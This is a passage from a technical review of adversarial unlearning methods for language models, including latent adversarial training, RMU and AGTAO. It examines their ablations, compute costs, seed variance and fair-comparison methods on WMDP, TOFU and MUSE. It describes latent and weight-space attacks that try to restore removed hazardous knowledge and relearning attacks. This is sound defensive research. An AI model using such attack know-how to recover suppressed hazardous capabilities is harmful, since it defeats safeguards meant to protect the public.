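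The whitened version showed weaker unlearning but less loss of general ability. With a summary of the books in the prompt, the adversary lowered familiarity from 0.130 to 0.119 under the whitened budget and from 0.116 to 0.039 under the ordinary one. MMLU rose slightly under the whitened budget. But the whitened version also used low-rank adapters, and its plain baseline already had a lower MMLU score, so the effect of the budget's shape can't be separated from that of the adapters.

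### More attack steps

Yuan and colleagues found that forgetting improved at first as they increased the number of attack steps, then worsened. At every step count they tried, including zero, the forget score stayed below that of the method without an adversary. Li and colleagues chose four steps after their own sweep.

More steps can also make the perturbation longer. After K steps of length η, its length can be at most Kη. With a step length of 1 and a budget of 6.4, the perturbation can reach a length of 4 after four steps and 6 after six, so the budget can't limit it until the seventh step. A sweep over the number of steps may therefore partly measure the effect of perturbation size. To separate the two effects, researchers could rescale every perturbation to the same length before updating the weights.

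A stronger attack might weaken forgetting. The forget loss applies only at the perturbed activations, so forgetting has to generalise to the unperturbed activations that ordinary questions produce. The farther the perturbation moves the activations, the less training on them may affect the model's normal answers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reports cases in which training for robustness made models less robust to new kinds of failure.

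A long search could also find a perturbation that supplies the answer instead of helping the model recall it. The adversary can adjust 4,096 numbers for each token, which is more than enough to encode a name. The model could then learn to ignore that signal while keeping the underlying fact. AGTAO's perturbations resemble names from the forget set, which is consistent with this explanation, but we would expect the same resemblance if the perturbations triggered real recall.

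TOFU could help tell these explanations apart, because its comparison model never learned about the fictitious authors. A researcher could run the same latent attack on that model and on the model before unlearning. If the attack produced the right answers as easily in both models, the attack itself would be supplying them. If it worked much better on the model that had learned the facts, it would be drawing on stored knowledge. Repeating the test with different numbers of steps could show whether longer attacks are more likely to supply the answer.

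Yuan and colleagues' stated conclusions about attack steps concern only the forget score. The best number of steps for forgetting could still be a bad choice overall if it damages the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. A developer choosing between four and six steps needs to know how much neighbouring knowledge the model loses at each setting relative to the gain in forgetting.

### Noise without a search

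Yuan and colleagues found that even with zero attack steps, which leave a small, randomly initialised perturbation that has not been optimised to restore the answer, forgetting improved compared with no perturbation.

For one token, a random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/64 of its length along the direction that most increases the answer's probability. That component is as likely to point away from the direction as towards it. Random noise should therefore have almost none of the direct effect that a search is meant to produce.

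Noise could still help by making forgetting apply to a wider range of activations. For a small random perturbation of length r in d dimensions, the average forget loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_f(h+\delta)\big]\;\approx\;\ell_f(h)+\frac{r^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2\ell_f(h)$$

The second term grows when the forget loss curves upward around the activation, meaning that the answer tends to become more likely at nearby activations. Training with noise discourages this curvature. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* derives an explicit regularisation term for gradient-based latent perturbations, so an adversary may also help partly by smoothing the loss.

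The search does seem to help, because the forget score fell further during the first few attack steps. But in most comparisons between plain and adversarial unlearning, the whole improvement is attributed to the adversary. A better baseline would add random noise with the same norm as the optimised perturbation. Noise adds almost no computation because it requires no attack steps, whereas six steps at layer 4 multiply the computation per training step by about 2.75, by the earlier estimate. If noise produced most of the improvement, the search would be hard to justify unless it also protected neighbouring facts or made the model more resistant to attacks.

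It is also unclear why random noise at layer 4 (zero attack steps) would help when an optimised perturbation at the embeddings (layer 0) does not. The budget may have been unsuitable for the embeddings, or noise may help only after the model has combined information from several tokens. The difference could also be partly chance, because Yuan and colleagues' sweeps used a single unlearned target. With about 57 neighbour questions per target, a score near 75% has a standard error of almost six points. Comparing settings on the same questions removes some of that uncertainty, but not the variation between training runs.

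### Settings that depend on one another

Changing one setting at a time can miss the best combination. An attack at layer 20 may need a larger budget than one at layer 4, and a larger budget may need more steps to search. A sweep that keeps the budget and number of steps at values chosen for layer 4 therefore favours layer 4. A small grid could test this by covering several layers, setting the budget to the same fraction of each layer's activation norm, and reporting both forget and neighbour scores.

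The retain set can also change which layer works. With Wikipedia text as the retain set, Adaptive RMU at layer 7 lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 63.7% to 23.7% and kept MMLU accuracy at 55.0%. When Huu-Tien and colleagues switched to WMDP's own retain texts, which are much closer to the forget set, biology accuracy at layer 7 stayed at 62.6%. Only layers 6 and 10 brought it below 30%, and both reduced MMLU accuracy to about 30%. A developer who changes the retain set to protect nearby knowledge may therefore need to choose the perturbation layer again.

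## Component ablations: what limits the damage

An adversarial unlearning method usually has some parts that serve only to protect the rest of the model. An ablation experiment removes or replaces one part of a method, retrains the model and compares the scores. If nothing else changed, the difference shows the effect of that part.

### Training on harmless text

The most common protection is the retain loss. Yuan and colleagues trained AdvGA and AdvNPO without a retain loss, with a cross-entropy (CE) retain loss, and with a KL divergence retain loss, so their RWKU results can also serve as an ablation. The table shows how many points each score rose when they added a retain loss. A rise on the neighbour set is good, but a rise on the forget set means the model remembers more of what it should have forgotten.

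| Model, method and retain loss | Neighbour score, plain method | Neighbour score, adversarial method | Forget score, adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, GA, CE | +1.6 | +5.7 | +5.4 |
| Llama-3, GA, KL | −4.3 | −4.1 | −3.2 |
| Llama-3, NPO, CE | +1.4 | +7.2 | +5.9 |
| Llama-3, NPO, KL | +2.5 | +6.1 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3.1, GA, CE | +15.5 | +33.3 | +11.8 |
| Llama-3.1, GA, KL | +23.2 | +35.5 | +19.0 |
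| Llama-3.1, NPO, CE | +3.6 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.1, NPO, KL | +4.9 | +4.4 | +2.0 |

In seven of the eight rows, the retain loss raised the adversarial method's neighbour score by more than it raised the forget score. Dropping the adversary is a worse trade-off, since in the same runs it recovers at most 0.77 neighbour points for each point of forgetting lost. A developer who finds the neighbour damage too high should therefore work on the retain loss before dropping the adversary. Yuan and colleagues report results only for equally weighted forget and retain losses, so it's unclear how much further a heavier retain loss would help.

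The effect is largest for AdvGA on Llama-3.1, where the retain loss also preserved most of the model's general factual knowledge. The factuality score was 28.8 without a retain loss, 52.7 with cross-entropy and 57.3 with KL divergence, against 61.2 for the original model. GA with KL divergence on Llama-3 is an exception that Yuan and colleagues don't explain. It lost about four points on neighbour knowledge with or without the adversary.

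### Imitating text or staying close to the original

Alongside their latent attacks, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models on harmless text without the adversary. They interleaved ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations for Llama-2, and for Llama-3 they penalised the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions on the same kind of text.

They suggest that the penalty preserves abilities better when the harmless text is poor relative to the model. The gradients show why this is plausible. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, p* the original model's probabilities, and e_y the vector with a 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 elsewhere. With respect to the model's output scores z, the gradients are

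$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{\partial z}=p-e_y \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z}=p-p^{*}$$

At the start of training p equals p*, so the KL gradient is zero and the penalty acts only once the model begins to drift. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to imitate the training text from the first step. If a weaker model wrote that text, a stronger model learns to write like the weaker one. The penalty needs an extra forward pass through the frozen original, which takes little compute compared with the attack.

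Sheshadri and colleagues report that the KL penalty generally worked better than interleaved fine-tuning, especially for more capable models, but they publish no comparison of the two on the same model. After refusal training with embedding and latent attacks, Llama-2 with interleaved fine-tuning was 1.0 point below its original MMLU score, and Llama-3 with the KL penalty was 2.5 points below. Llama-3's larger drop is little evidence against the penalty, because the models differ in many other ways.

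Yuan and colleagues' results are also mixed. With the adversary, cross-entropy kept more neighbouring knowledge on Llama-3, while KL divergence kept more on Llama-3.1. However, their retain texts were synthetic. If each model wrote its own, the texts were no worse than the model's usual output, and Sheshadri and colleagues' reason for preferring the KL penalty would not apply.

A retain loss can still miss some damage. Shankar and colleagues describe how a model can learn to treat words from the forget set as triggers, so that it gives a worse answer to a harmless question containing one of them. In the work they review, adding random noise while training on the retain set made the model significantly more robust to this problem without weakening forgetting. Adding noise would be worth trying alongside an inner adversary. If the noise perturbs the activations, the retain loss would cover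 a region around each activation, as the forget loss already does.

### Unstable training

Sheshadri and colleagues call interleaved fine-tuning and "NaN handling" key to stable training. NaN, short for "not a number", is what a computer returns for an undefined calculation. If the loss on one batch is NaN, its gradients are too, and a single update can destroy the model. They also tried adding latent attacks to R2D2, the token-search method, but dropped this because training was unstable.

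They don't say where the NaNs came from. One likely source is the forget loss in their GA experiments, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a forget-set token. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, any p above about 0.998 rounds to 1, and the loss becomes −log(0). Plain unlearning makes this less likely because it lowers p, whereas the adversary is designed to raise p.

A common fix is to skip any batch that produces a NaN. If this explanation is right, skipping would discard the batches where the attack worked best, and the model would never train against the strongest perturbations. Computing the loss directly from the output scores avoids the NaNs without discarding any batches.

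### Whitened perturbations and low-rank adapters

Another way to limit the damage is to restrict which perturbations the adversary may use. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in the whitened version of their Harry Potter experiment, where the limit on perturbation size scales with the spread of real activations.

They found the main directions of variation by principal component analysis. Let the columns of a matrix U be these directions and the diagonal entries of Λ the variance along each one. The adversary chooses a perturbation ν in the whitened space, and the program converts it back before adding it to the activations:

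$$\delta = U\Lambda^{1/2}\nu, \qquad \|\nu\|_2\le\epsilon$$

The adversary can move within a ball in the whitened space, which is an ellipsoid in the original activation space. If the standard deviation of activations is ten times as large in one direction as in another, the adversary can move ten times as far in the first.

The whitened version also trained low-rank adapters (rank 64) on all linear layers instead of updating the weights directly. The table compares its results with those of the original experiment. The original model scored 0.467 on MMLU. The familiarity scores come from the test that included a summary of the books in the prompt.

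| Method | MMLU, first experiment | MMLU, whitened and low-rank | Familiarity, first experiment | Familiarity, whitened and low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | 0.463 | 0.437 | 0.071 | 0.085 |
| WHP-C | 0.456 | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| WHP-C-LAT | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.039 | 0.119 |

In the second experiment, MMLU was higher with LAT than with the plain method, but the LAT score was practically the same in both experiments. The plain method scored 2.4 points lower in the second, so LAT looks harmless there mainly because its baseline was already lower.

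Whitening can't have caused that fall, because it changes only the adversary's perturbations, and neither WHP nor WHP-C has an adversary. The adapters are the most likely cause, unless some other setting changed too. *LUNE* (2025) presents a method that unlearns by training low-rank adapters on negative examples, and interprets its results as support for the hypothesis that adapters focus the updates on the intended behaviour and so reduce over-unlearning. But in the Harry Potter experiment, adapters seem to have coincided with more damage.

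The two finished LAT models have equal MMLU scores, and the original shows more forgetting on all five familiarity tests, so this evidence gives no reason to prefer the variant. Whitening may still be useful, but testing it requires two combinations that Sheshadri and colleagues don't report: adapters with an ordinary budget, and direct updates with a whitened budget.

### A penalty on conflicting gradients

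The most detailed ablations come from AGTAO, which Li and colleagues published in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. It combines an inner adversary with two protections: a penalty on conflicting gradients and a gate that controls when the attack runs.

Let g_f be the gradient of the forget loss with respect to the weights and g_r the gradient of the retain loss. A small step of size η that lowers the forget loss changes the retain loss by approximately

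$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_r\approx-\eta\,g_f\cdot g_r$$

If the dot product is negative, the step that removes the target knowledge also makes the model worse on the retain set. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step has no first-order effect on the retain loss. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which they call adaptive orthogonality:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AO}}=\mathbb{1}\big[g_f\cdot g_r<0\big]\left(\frac{1-\cos(g_f,g_r)}{2}\right)^{\gamma}$$

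The first factor is 1 when the gradients conflict and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is 1 when the gradients are directly opposed, shrinks towards 0.5 as they approach a right angle, and drops to 0 at a right angle. The penalty pushes the model towards weights at which forgetting and retaining no longer conflict.

The penalty depends on gradients, so its own gradient requires second derivatives of both losses, which take a lot of computation. Approximating them with finite differences, one of the less demanding methods, takes another forward and backward pass on each batch. This adds six units of computation to the six in a plain training step, slightly more than the 5.5 units added by AGTAO's four attack steps at layer 10. A step with both the penalty and the attack would take about 2.9 times as much computation as a plain one. If the method trains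 all the weights of a 7B model, the two gradients also occupy 14 gigabytes each at two bytes per number.

Li and colleagues concede that the adversary adds computation but give no timings, and they don't mention the computation the penalty requires. They do criticise an earlier method, projected-gradient unlearning, because its projections take a lot of computation.

### A gate for the attack

The gate keeps the attack off during the first of five epochs, which serves as a warm-up. After that, the attack runs only when the gradient norm is below 0.6 times its value at the end of the warm-up. Li and colleagues chose 0.6 by grid search. They argue that an attack early in training, when the gradients are large and unstable, can make the model collapse before it has learned to resist.

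AGTAO uses a small gradient as a sign that the loss landscape is flat, but the gradient is also zero at the bottom of a narrow valley. AGTAO's forget loss resembles NPO's, so its gradient shrinks as the answers become unlikely. The gate may therefore open mostly because the model has already forgotten a lot.

A gate also saves computation. At least one epoch in five has no attacks, so the average computation the adversary adds falls from 5.5 units to at most 4.4. Li and colleagues don't report how often the gate was open in the other four epochs.

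### What the AGTAO ablations show

The ablations use Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, with 10% of the authors as the forget set. Forget quality is the logarithm of the p-value, so zero is ideal. KUR, the knowledge unlearning ratio, averages four measures of how much the model remembers. The table includes SimNPO, the version of NPO without a reference model, because its forget loss is almost the same as AGTAO's.

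| Model | Forget quality | KUR | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −46.91 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| SimNPO with a retain loss | −13.96 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| AGTAO | −9.43 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| AGTAO without the gradient penalty | −10.00 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| AGTAO with hard projection | −11.39 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
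| AGTAO without the adversary | −31.59 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Removing the gradient penalty lowered utility from 0.59 to 0.39 and fluency from 0.90 to 0.31, while forgetting barely changed. This is the clearest evidence that a specific component can limit the damage from adversarial unlearning. Hard projection, which forces the gradients to be perpendicular instead of penalising conflict between them, recovered most of the lost fluency but less than half of the lost utility.

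The comparison without the adversary is harder to interpret. The model trained without it had a KUR of 0.94, meaning it had forgotten nothing, so it naturally kept its abilities. Its utility of 0.58, almost the same as with the full method, therefore doesn't show that the adversary has no effect on utility.

The version without the adversary forgot surprisingly little, with a KUR of 0.94, while SimNPO, which also has no adversary, reached 0.20. Perhaps the gradient penalty blocks forgetting when no attack counteracts it, or perhaps the settings suit only the complete method. Either way, the drop from 0.94 to 0.01 overstates what the adversary adds to a working method.

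SimNPO can serve as a substitute for the missing version with neither the adversary nor the penalty. Going from SimNPO to AGTAO without the penalty lowers utility from 0.52 to 0.39 and KUR from 0.20 to 0.03. By this rough comparison, the adversary alone lowers utility by 0.13, and adding the penalty more than reverses that loss. Fluency, however, rises from 0.21 to 0.31.

Without the gate, KUR rose from 0.01 to 0.60, forget quality fell to −20.44 and fluency fell to 0.75. An adversary that attacks too early or too often can evidently prevent forgetting, and Yuan and colleagues likewise found that too many attack steps weaken it. The ablation appears to remove the warm-up and the threshold together. A warm-up alone might give most of the benefit, and it has no threshold to tune.

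*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) also targets gradient conflict, and its latent attack needs far less computation. The adversary attacks a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise undesired content from one layer's activations. In a single step, the adversary changes every coordinate of those activations by the full budget in the direction that raises the probe's loss. Unlearning then freezes the probe and moves the forget-set activations deep into the region the probe classifies as harmless. The large model never has to run during the attack itself. However, the probe is trained on the original model's activations, which may become a poor guide as unlearning changes the model.

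### How much weight the AGTAO results can bear

TOFU's utility score favours the gradient penalty because it is computed partly on the retain set, whose gradients the penalty protects. A harder test is the computer security subject in MMLU, which is close to WMDP's hazardous cybersecurity material. On Zephyr-7B, AGTAO scored 68 on this subject, against 65 for the original model and 45 for RMU, and lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 44.0% to 25.3%. The subject has only 100 questions, so the standard error is nearly five points. The gain over the original model is within one standard error, but the lead over RMU is much larger. Li and colleagues ran no ablations on WMDP, so it is unclear whether the penalty, the gate or something else protected this knowledge.

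The TOFU scores are averages over three evaluations, reported without standard errors. A 20-point difference in utility is probably real, but a difference of one or two points is not worth interpreting. The main results also list a KUR of 1.44 for GA with a retain loss. KUR is an average of four proportions, which can't exceed 1, so either the entry is wrong or the measure is on an unusual scale.

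A model unlearned with AGTAO also behaves differently from a retrained model on the forgotten material. Its KUR is 0.01, far below the retrained model's 0.29, and its forget quality is far below the threshold at which the two models differ significantly (−1.3 in base-10 logarithms, −3.0 in natural ones). In the published examples, it outputs a polite denial that it has any information about a forgotten author. A developer may want this, but the forget loss only makes the original answers less likely, and Li and colleagues don't explain where the refusals come from.

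The examples are unreliable. One table shows replies to a forget-set question from MUSE's news articles, about the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. The next table is supposed to show a retain-set question, but it repeats the same question, replies and praise for AGTAO's refusal to answer, which would be a failure if the question did belong to the retain set.

Some of the fluency scores also can't belong to the sentences beside them. In one TOFU example, plain NPO outputs a grammatical sentence saying that an author writes science fiction, but the score given is 0.02, which is NPO's average for the whole benchmark. The ablation scores don't depend on these examples, but the errors are a good reason for another group to repeat the ablations.

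## Reruns by other groups and the spread of reported results

People who propose a method know how to set it up, so they may get better results from it than others would. Three later papers trained models with LAT, although it was not their main subject. Li and colleagues used it as a baseline for AGTAO, Che and colleagues included it in a benchmark of unlearning methods, and *Deep Ignorance* compared it with filtering dangerous text out of the training data. The AGTAO team shares no members with the group that first used LAT for unlearning, but it had its own method to promote. Stephen Casper, who worked on the original LAT paper, also worked on the benchmark and *Deep Ignorance*.

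### LAT as a baseline for AGTAO

Li and colleagues ran RMU and LAT on WMDP, TOFU and MUSE. The WMDP and MMLU rows in the table are for Zephyr-7B.

| Measure | Original | RMU | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 65 | 45 | 46 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (lower is better) | 44.0 | 28.2 | 26.4 |
| TOFU utility | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
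| TOFU fluency | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| TOFU KUR (lower is better) | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| MUSE News, retain-set knowledge | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| MUSE News, fluency | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MUSE Books, retain-set knowledge | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| MUSE Books, fluency | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

LAT scored below RMU on overall MMLU and on every utility and fluency measure from TOFU and MUSE. It also forgot more on all three benchmarks, so the extra forgetting may explain some of its lower ability.

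In computer security, the MMLU subject closest to the forgotten material, RMU lost 20 points and LAT lost 19, a difference of one question out of 100. A 20-point loss in one subject lowers the MMLU average by about 0.35 points, which is about a third of RMU's total loss of 1.0 point and about a sixth of LAT's 2.2. LAT's additional loss must therefore come from other subjects, which we wouldn't expect if an adversary mainly damaged the knowledge nearest its target. However, RMU had already removed half of the model's margin over guessing in computer security, so there was less left to lose.

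These results don't isolate the adversary's effect, because the two methods also use different forget losses. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector. The LAT baseline minimises −log(1 − p), the bounded loss that Sheshadri and colleagues used for their version of GA, while the adversary tries to raise p. Isolating the effect would require comparing the LAT baseline with the same loss and no adversary. Li and colleagues did not run that comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues did, and adding the adversary raised MMLU by 8.6 points.

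The LAT baseline in the AGTAO experiment is better understood as a rerun of GA-LAT. If so, the two groups' results roughly agree. GA-LAT lowered MMLU scores by 3.3 points in the original experiment, which removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge, and by 2.2 points in the AGTAO experiment, which removed only cybersecurity knowledge. The comparison is loose because the AGTAO appendix doesn't give LAT's perturbation layer, norm budget or number of attack steps. The appendix also credits the method to a 2025 paper about refusal rather than to the unlearning experiments.

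### Two benchmarks with LAT

Che and colleagues' *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* includes a more closely matched pair, RMU and RMU with LAT, which used the same forget loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The listed settings were also the same, with both versions training layers 5 to 7 and using a retain weight of 90, a target length of 20, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of eight. With LAT, the model scored slightly higher on MMLU, but less of its biology knowledge was removed.

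The reported models are the best of eight checkpoints for each method, according to an unlearning score:

$$S=\frac{(W_0-W)-(U_0-U)}{W_0-0.25}$$

W is accuracy on WMDP biology, and U is a utility score weighted half on MT-Bench and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval. The subscript 0 marks the original model. Utility was 0.65 for the original model, 0.59 for RMU and 0.60 for RMU with LAT. The unlearning score was 0.84 for RMU and 0.73 for RMU with LAT.

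From the reported results alone, LAT appears to lose one point less utility than plain RMU. But 0.73 was the best score among the eight LAT checkpoints, which limits how well any of them could have done. If one of the eight had reached RMU's 26% on WMDP, it would have lost 44 points of biology accuracy and, to score no more than 0.73, at least 11 points of utility (44 − 0.73 × 45 ≈ 11). Plain RMU lost 6 points of utility. So either no LAT checkpoint forgot as much as plain RMU, or one did and lost at least 5 points more utility. Che and colleagues released 64 models, including all eight checkpoints of each version, so another group could find out which is true without training anything.

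The pair in *Deep Ignorance* uses circuit breaking on a 6.9-billion-parameter model the team trained from scratch. The tests are well suited to measuring side effects because they separate general knowledge from harmless knowledge close to the target. For general knowledge, the team used a version of MMLU without four biology-related subjects, and for nearby knowledge, a version with only high-school and college biology. The team also tested everyday reasoning and reading with PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA.

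The researchers describe the effects of circuit breaking on general ability as minor, with or without LAT, but they publish these scores only as charts. They do give exact averages over MMLU and the other three tests for four models trained on differently filtered data. These averages range from 55.5% to 57.9%, and the LAMBADA scores range from 47.3% to 54.1%. Separate pretraining runs on different data should vary more than two fine-tuned versions of one model, so this range overstates the noise in the LAT comparison. Still, a "minor" effect could easily include a loss of one or two points. The team released both circuit-breaking models, and the LAT version is one of four that EleutherAI recommends starting with in its model card for *deep ignorance unfiltered*, so exact scores should be easy to get.

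### How much plain RMU varies

The losses from RMU without an adversary vary far more between papers than the adversary's effect does within them. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the largest losses in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, where they used RMU as a baseline for their own method. They removed hazardous knowledge and, in a separate experiment, the dates of twentieth-century events.

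| Source | Model | Knowledge removed | Forget score | MMLU | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Biology and cybersecurity | 62.5 → 31.9 and 43.2 → 28.4 | 59.9 → 59.2 | 0.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 1.0 |
| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biology | 70 → 26 | 64 → 59 | 5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Dates | 68.4 → 33.0 | 65.1 → 56.8 | 8.3 |
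| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Cybersecurity | 57.6 → 28.7 | 65.1 → 52.8 | 12.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 64.0 → 26.7 | 65.1 → 45.5 | 19.6 |

In the two cybersecurity-only experiments, RMU reached almost the same forget score, but it lost 1.0 point of MMLU in one and 12.3 in the other. Adding LAT to RMU lowered MMLU by 1.2 points in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, much less than the difference between those two results. A small effect can still be real when both versions share a model, a dataset and a training program, because most of the differences between laboratories cancel out. But it makes no sense to compare the adversarial result from one paper with the plain result from another. Someone who compared RMU-LAT on Zephyr (1.9 points lost) with plain RMU on Llama-3.1 (12.3 points lost) would conclude that adversarial training protects general ability.

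The choice of model can't explain the whole spread, since RMU's loss on Llama-3.1 ranged from 8.3 to 19.6 points depending on what it removed. The training data also differed. Xiao and colleagues built small forget sets from 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, with three short sentences for each question. They took their retain text from the same field as the forget set, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia. Huu-Tien and colleagues found that forgetting with RMU is harder when the retain text is close to the forget set. A run with such text may therefore have to continue for longer and do more damage.

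The stopping rule could make this worse. Xiao and colleagues stopped each run when the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by a set amount. They chose a separate limit for each method, high enough to bring the forget score near 25% while keeping MMLU reasonable. With RMU, the WikiText loss rose by 20% to 30%. If the original loss was 2 nats per token, a 20% rise multiplies perplexity by e^0.4, or about 1.5, which seriously damages a model's ability to predict ordinary text. When the researchers used the same RMU training objective but filtered shared directions out of its gradients, MMLU fell by only 1.0 to 1.4 points on the two hazardous topics, so the drops of 12 and 20 points are not a fixed property of RMU.

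Results for other plain methods vary just as much. On MUSE's news articles, NPO without a retain loss removed four-fifths of the retain-set knowledge in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues report a loss of only a seventh, from 0.35 to 0.30, for what should be the same method. GA made the model reproduce more of the forgotten articles in Yuan and colleagues' experiment but almost none in Li and colleagues', where the score fell from 0.90 to 0.01. The two groups' original models also scored differently on retain-set knowledge (0.55 and 0.35), so the groups must have started from different models or scored the answers differently. Shankar and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluations among the field's open problems.

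### Equal forgetting, equal damage or equal computation

To compare two methods fairly, a researcher has to hold something equal, such as the amount of forgetting. The researcher can train a model with each method until both reach the same forget score, then compare the abilities that remain. This comparison suits a developer who has to bring hazardous knowledge below a fixed level.

Another way to compare methods is to set a disruption budget, such as a 1% rise in loss on ordinary text, and stop each run when it reaches that limit. The better method is the one whose model has forgotten more by then. Researchers developing a method can run this test without a retain loss to see how much the forgetting itself damages the model before any repair. The budget has to be small, because nobody would want to use a model that has lost much of its general ability, and it hardly matters which method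 made such a model forget more.

A comparison at equal computation gives each method the same number of GPU hours or passes through the network. It matters most to someone with limited hardware, and it includes the attack steps that a comparison at equal numbers of updates leaves out.

An example with invented numbers shows how the ranking can change. Suppose a model starts with 65% accuracy on WMDP and 60% on MMLU. Each cell in the table gives WMDP accuracy, then MMLU accuracy.

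| Computation used | Plain method | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40 / 59 | – |
| 2 units | 32 / 58 | 50 / 59 |
| 4 units | 28 / 55 | 40 / 58 |
| 8 units | 25 / 50 | 28 / 57 |

When both methods lower WMDP to 28%, the adversarial method is better because it keeps 57% on MMLU, compared with 55% for the plain method. If each may lose at most two MMLU points, the plain method is better because it lowers WMDP to 32%, while the adversarial method only reaches 40%. At four units of computation, neither is clearly better, because the plain method has removed 12 more points of hazardous knowledge but also lost 3 more points of general ability.

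Comparing the methods at equal forgetting and at equal damage favors different methods here because their trade-off curves cross. The plain method is better for mild forgetting and the adversarial one for thorough forgetting. If the allowed loss were three MMLU points instead of two, the adversarial method would also be better at equal damage. One model per method can't show whether the curves cross, so a paper needs results from several checkpoints or training strengths for each method.

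The result can also depend on how damage is measured. In Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity experiment, plain GA raised the WikiText loss by 50% and RMU raised it by 21%, so a limit on damage based on WikiText would favour RMU. But GA lowered MMLU by only 3.8 points, compared with 12.3 for RMU, so a limit based on MMLU would favour GA.

The same paper gives a good example of matching. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every epoch for two versions of one method, then compared checkpoints with nearly equal forget scores and WikiText losses. On cybersecurity, the forget scores were 23.6% and 23.9%, but one version took 96 steps and the other took 208. On biology, they took 154 and 231. The versions were nearly equal on two of the three criteria, but the number of steps differed by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

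A longer run at a lower learning rate can also reach the same forget score with less damage, because the retain loss has more steps to correct it. By the earlier estimate, a run without an adversary could take 2.75 times as many steps as one with an attack at layer 4, using the same total computation. At a lower learning rate, those extra steps might provide some of the benefit that papers attribute to the adversary.

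### Seeds, tuning and the best checkpoint

Two training runs with identical settings give slightly different models if the random seed changes. The standard errors in Sheshadri and colleagues' RMU experiments imply that MMLU varies between runs with a standard deviation of about half a point. Seeds therefore can't explain a spread of 19 points between papers, but they do matter for a difference of 1.2. If s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference between two methods, then putting that difference k standard errors away from zero takes

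$$n = 2\left(\frac{k\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

runs of each method. With s = 0.54, d = 1.2 and k = 3, this comes to four runs. If s were 1.5 points on another model, it would be 28.

Li and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new model for each of their three evaluations on TOFU and MUSE. Testing one model three times reduces the randomness in its answers but not in its training. If each method is run once, as in the benchmark by Che and colleagues, and results vary as much as they did on Zephyr, a gap of 1.2 points is only about 1.6 standard errors.

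Unequal tuning is probably a bigger problem. Li and colleagues tuned AGTAO but don't describe tuning LAT or RMU, which could make LAT's drawbacks look larger than they have to be. Using the same settings with and without the adversary, as Che and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because an adversary changes the size of the forget gradient and so may change the best retain weight.

The same setting can have opposite effects on different models. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) reports results for RMU at several values of c, the length of the target vector. In one set of runs, raising c from 0 to 2 lowered the forget score (lower is better) from 0.60 to 0.41 on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, but raised it from 0.60 to 0.67 on Llama-2-7B. The retain scores changed by about 0.02 or less. A researcher who copied the best value from one model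 to the other would get a weak baseline and could easily attribute the poor result to the method rather than the setting.

Choosing the best checkpoint also biases the reported score upward. If eight independent checkpoints were equally good and differed only by noise, the best would score about 1.4 standard deviations above their average. The best of 20 would score about 1.9 standard deviations above it, which is almost a point too high if the standard deviation is half a point. The real bias is smaller because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another. It mostly cancels when the methods being compared have the same number of checkpoints, as in the benchmark by Che and colleagues, but otherwise it favours the method with more settings to choose from. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

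## Comparisons with weight-space adversaries and methods without an adversary

An adversary that perturbs the weights during training imitates a relearning attack more closely than a latent adversary, which perturbs the activations. Other methods use no adversary and restrict the directions in which unlearning may change the model. If either approach resists relearning as well as latent adversarial training does, with less computation or less lost ability, a developer worried about fine-tuning has little reason to use a latent adversary.

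### Perturbing the weights once per step

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) began as a way to help models generalise. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply it to unlearning. Before each update, they shift the weights θ a distance ρ in the direction that most raises the forget loss:

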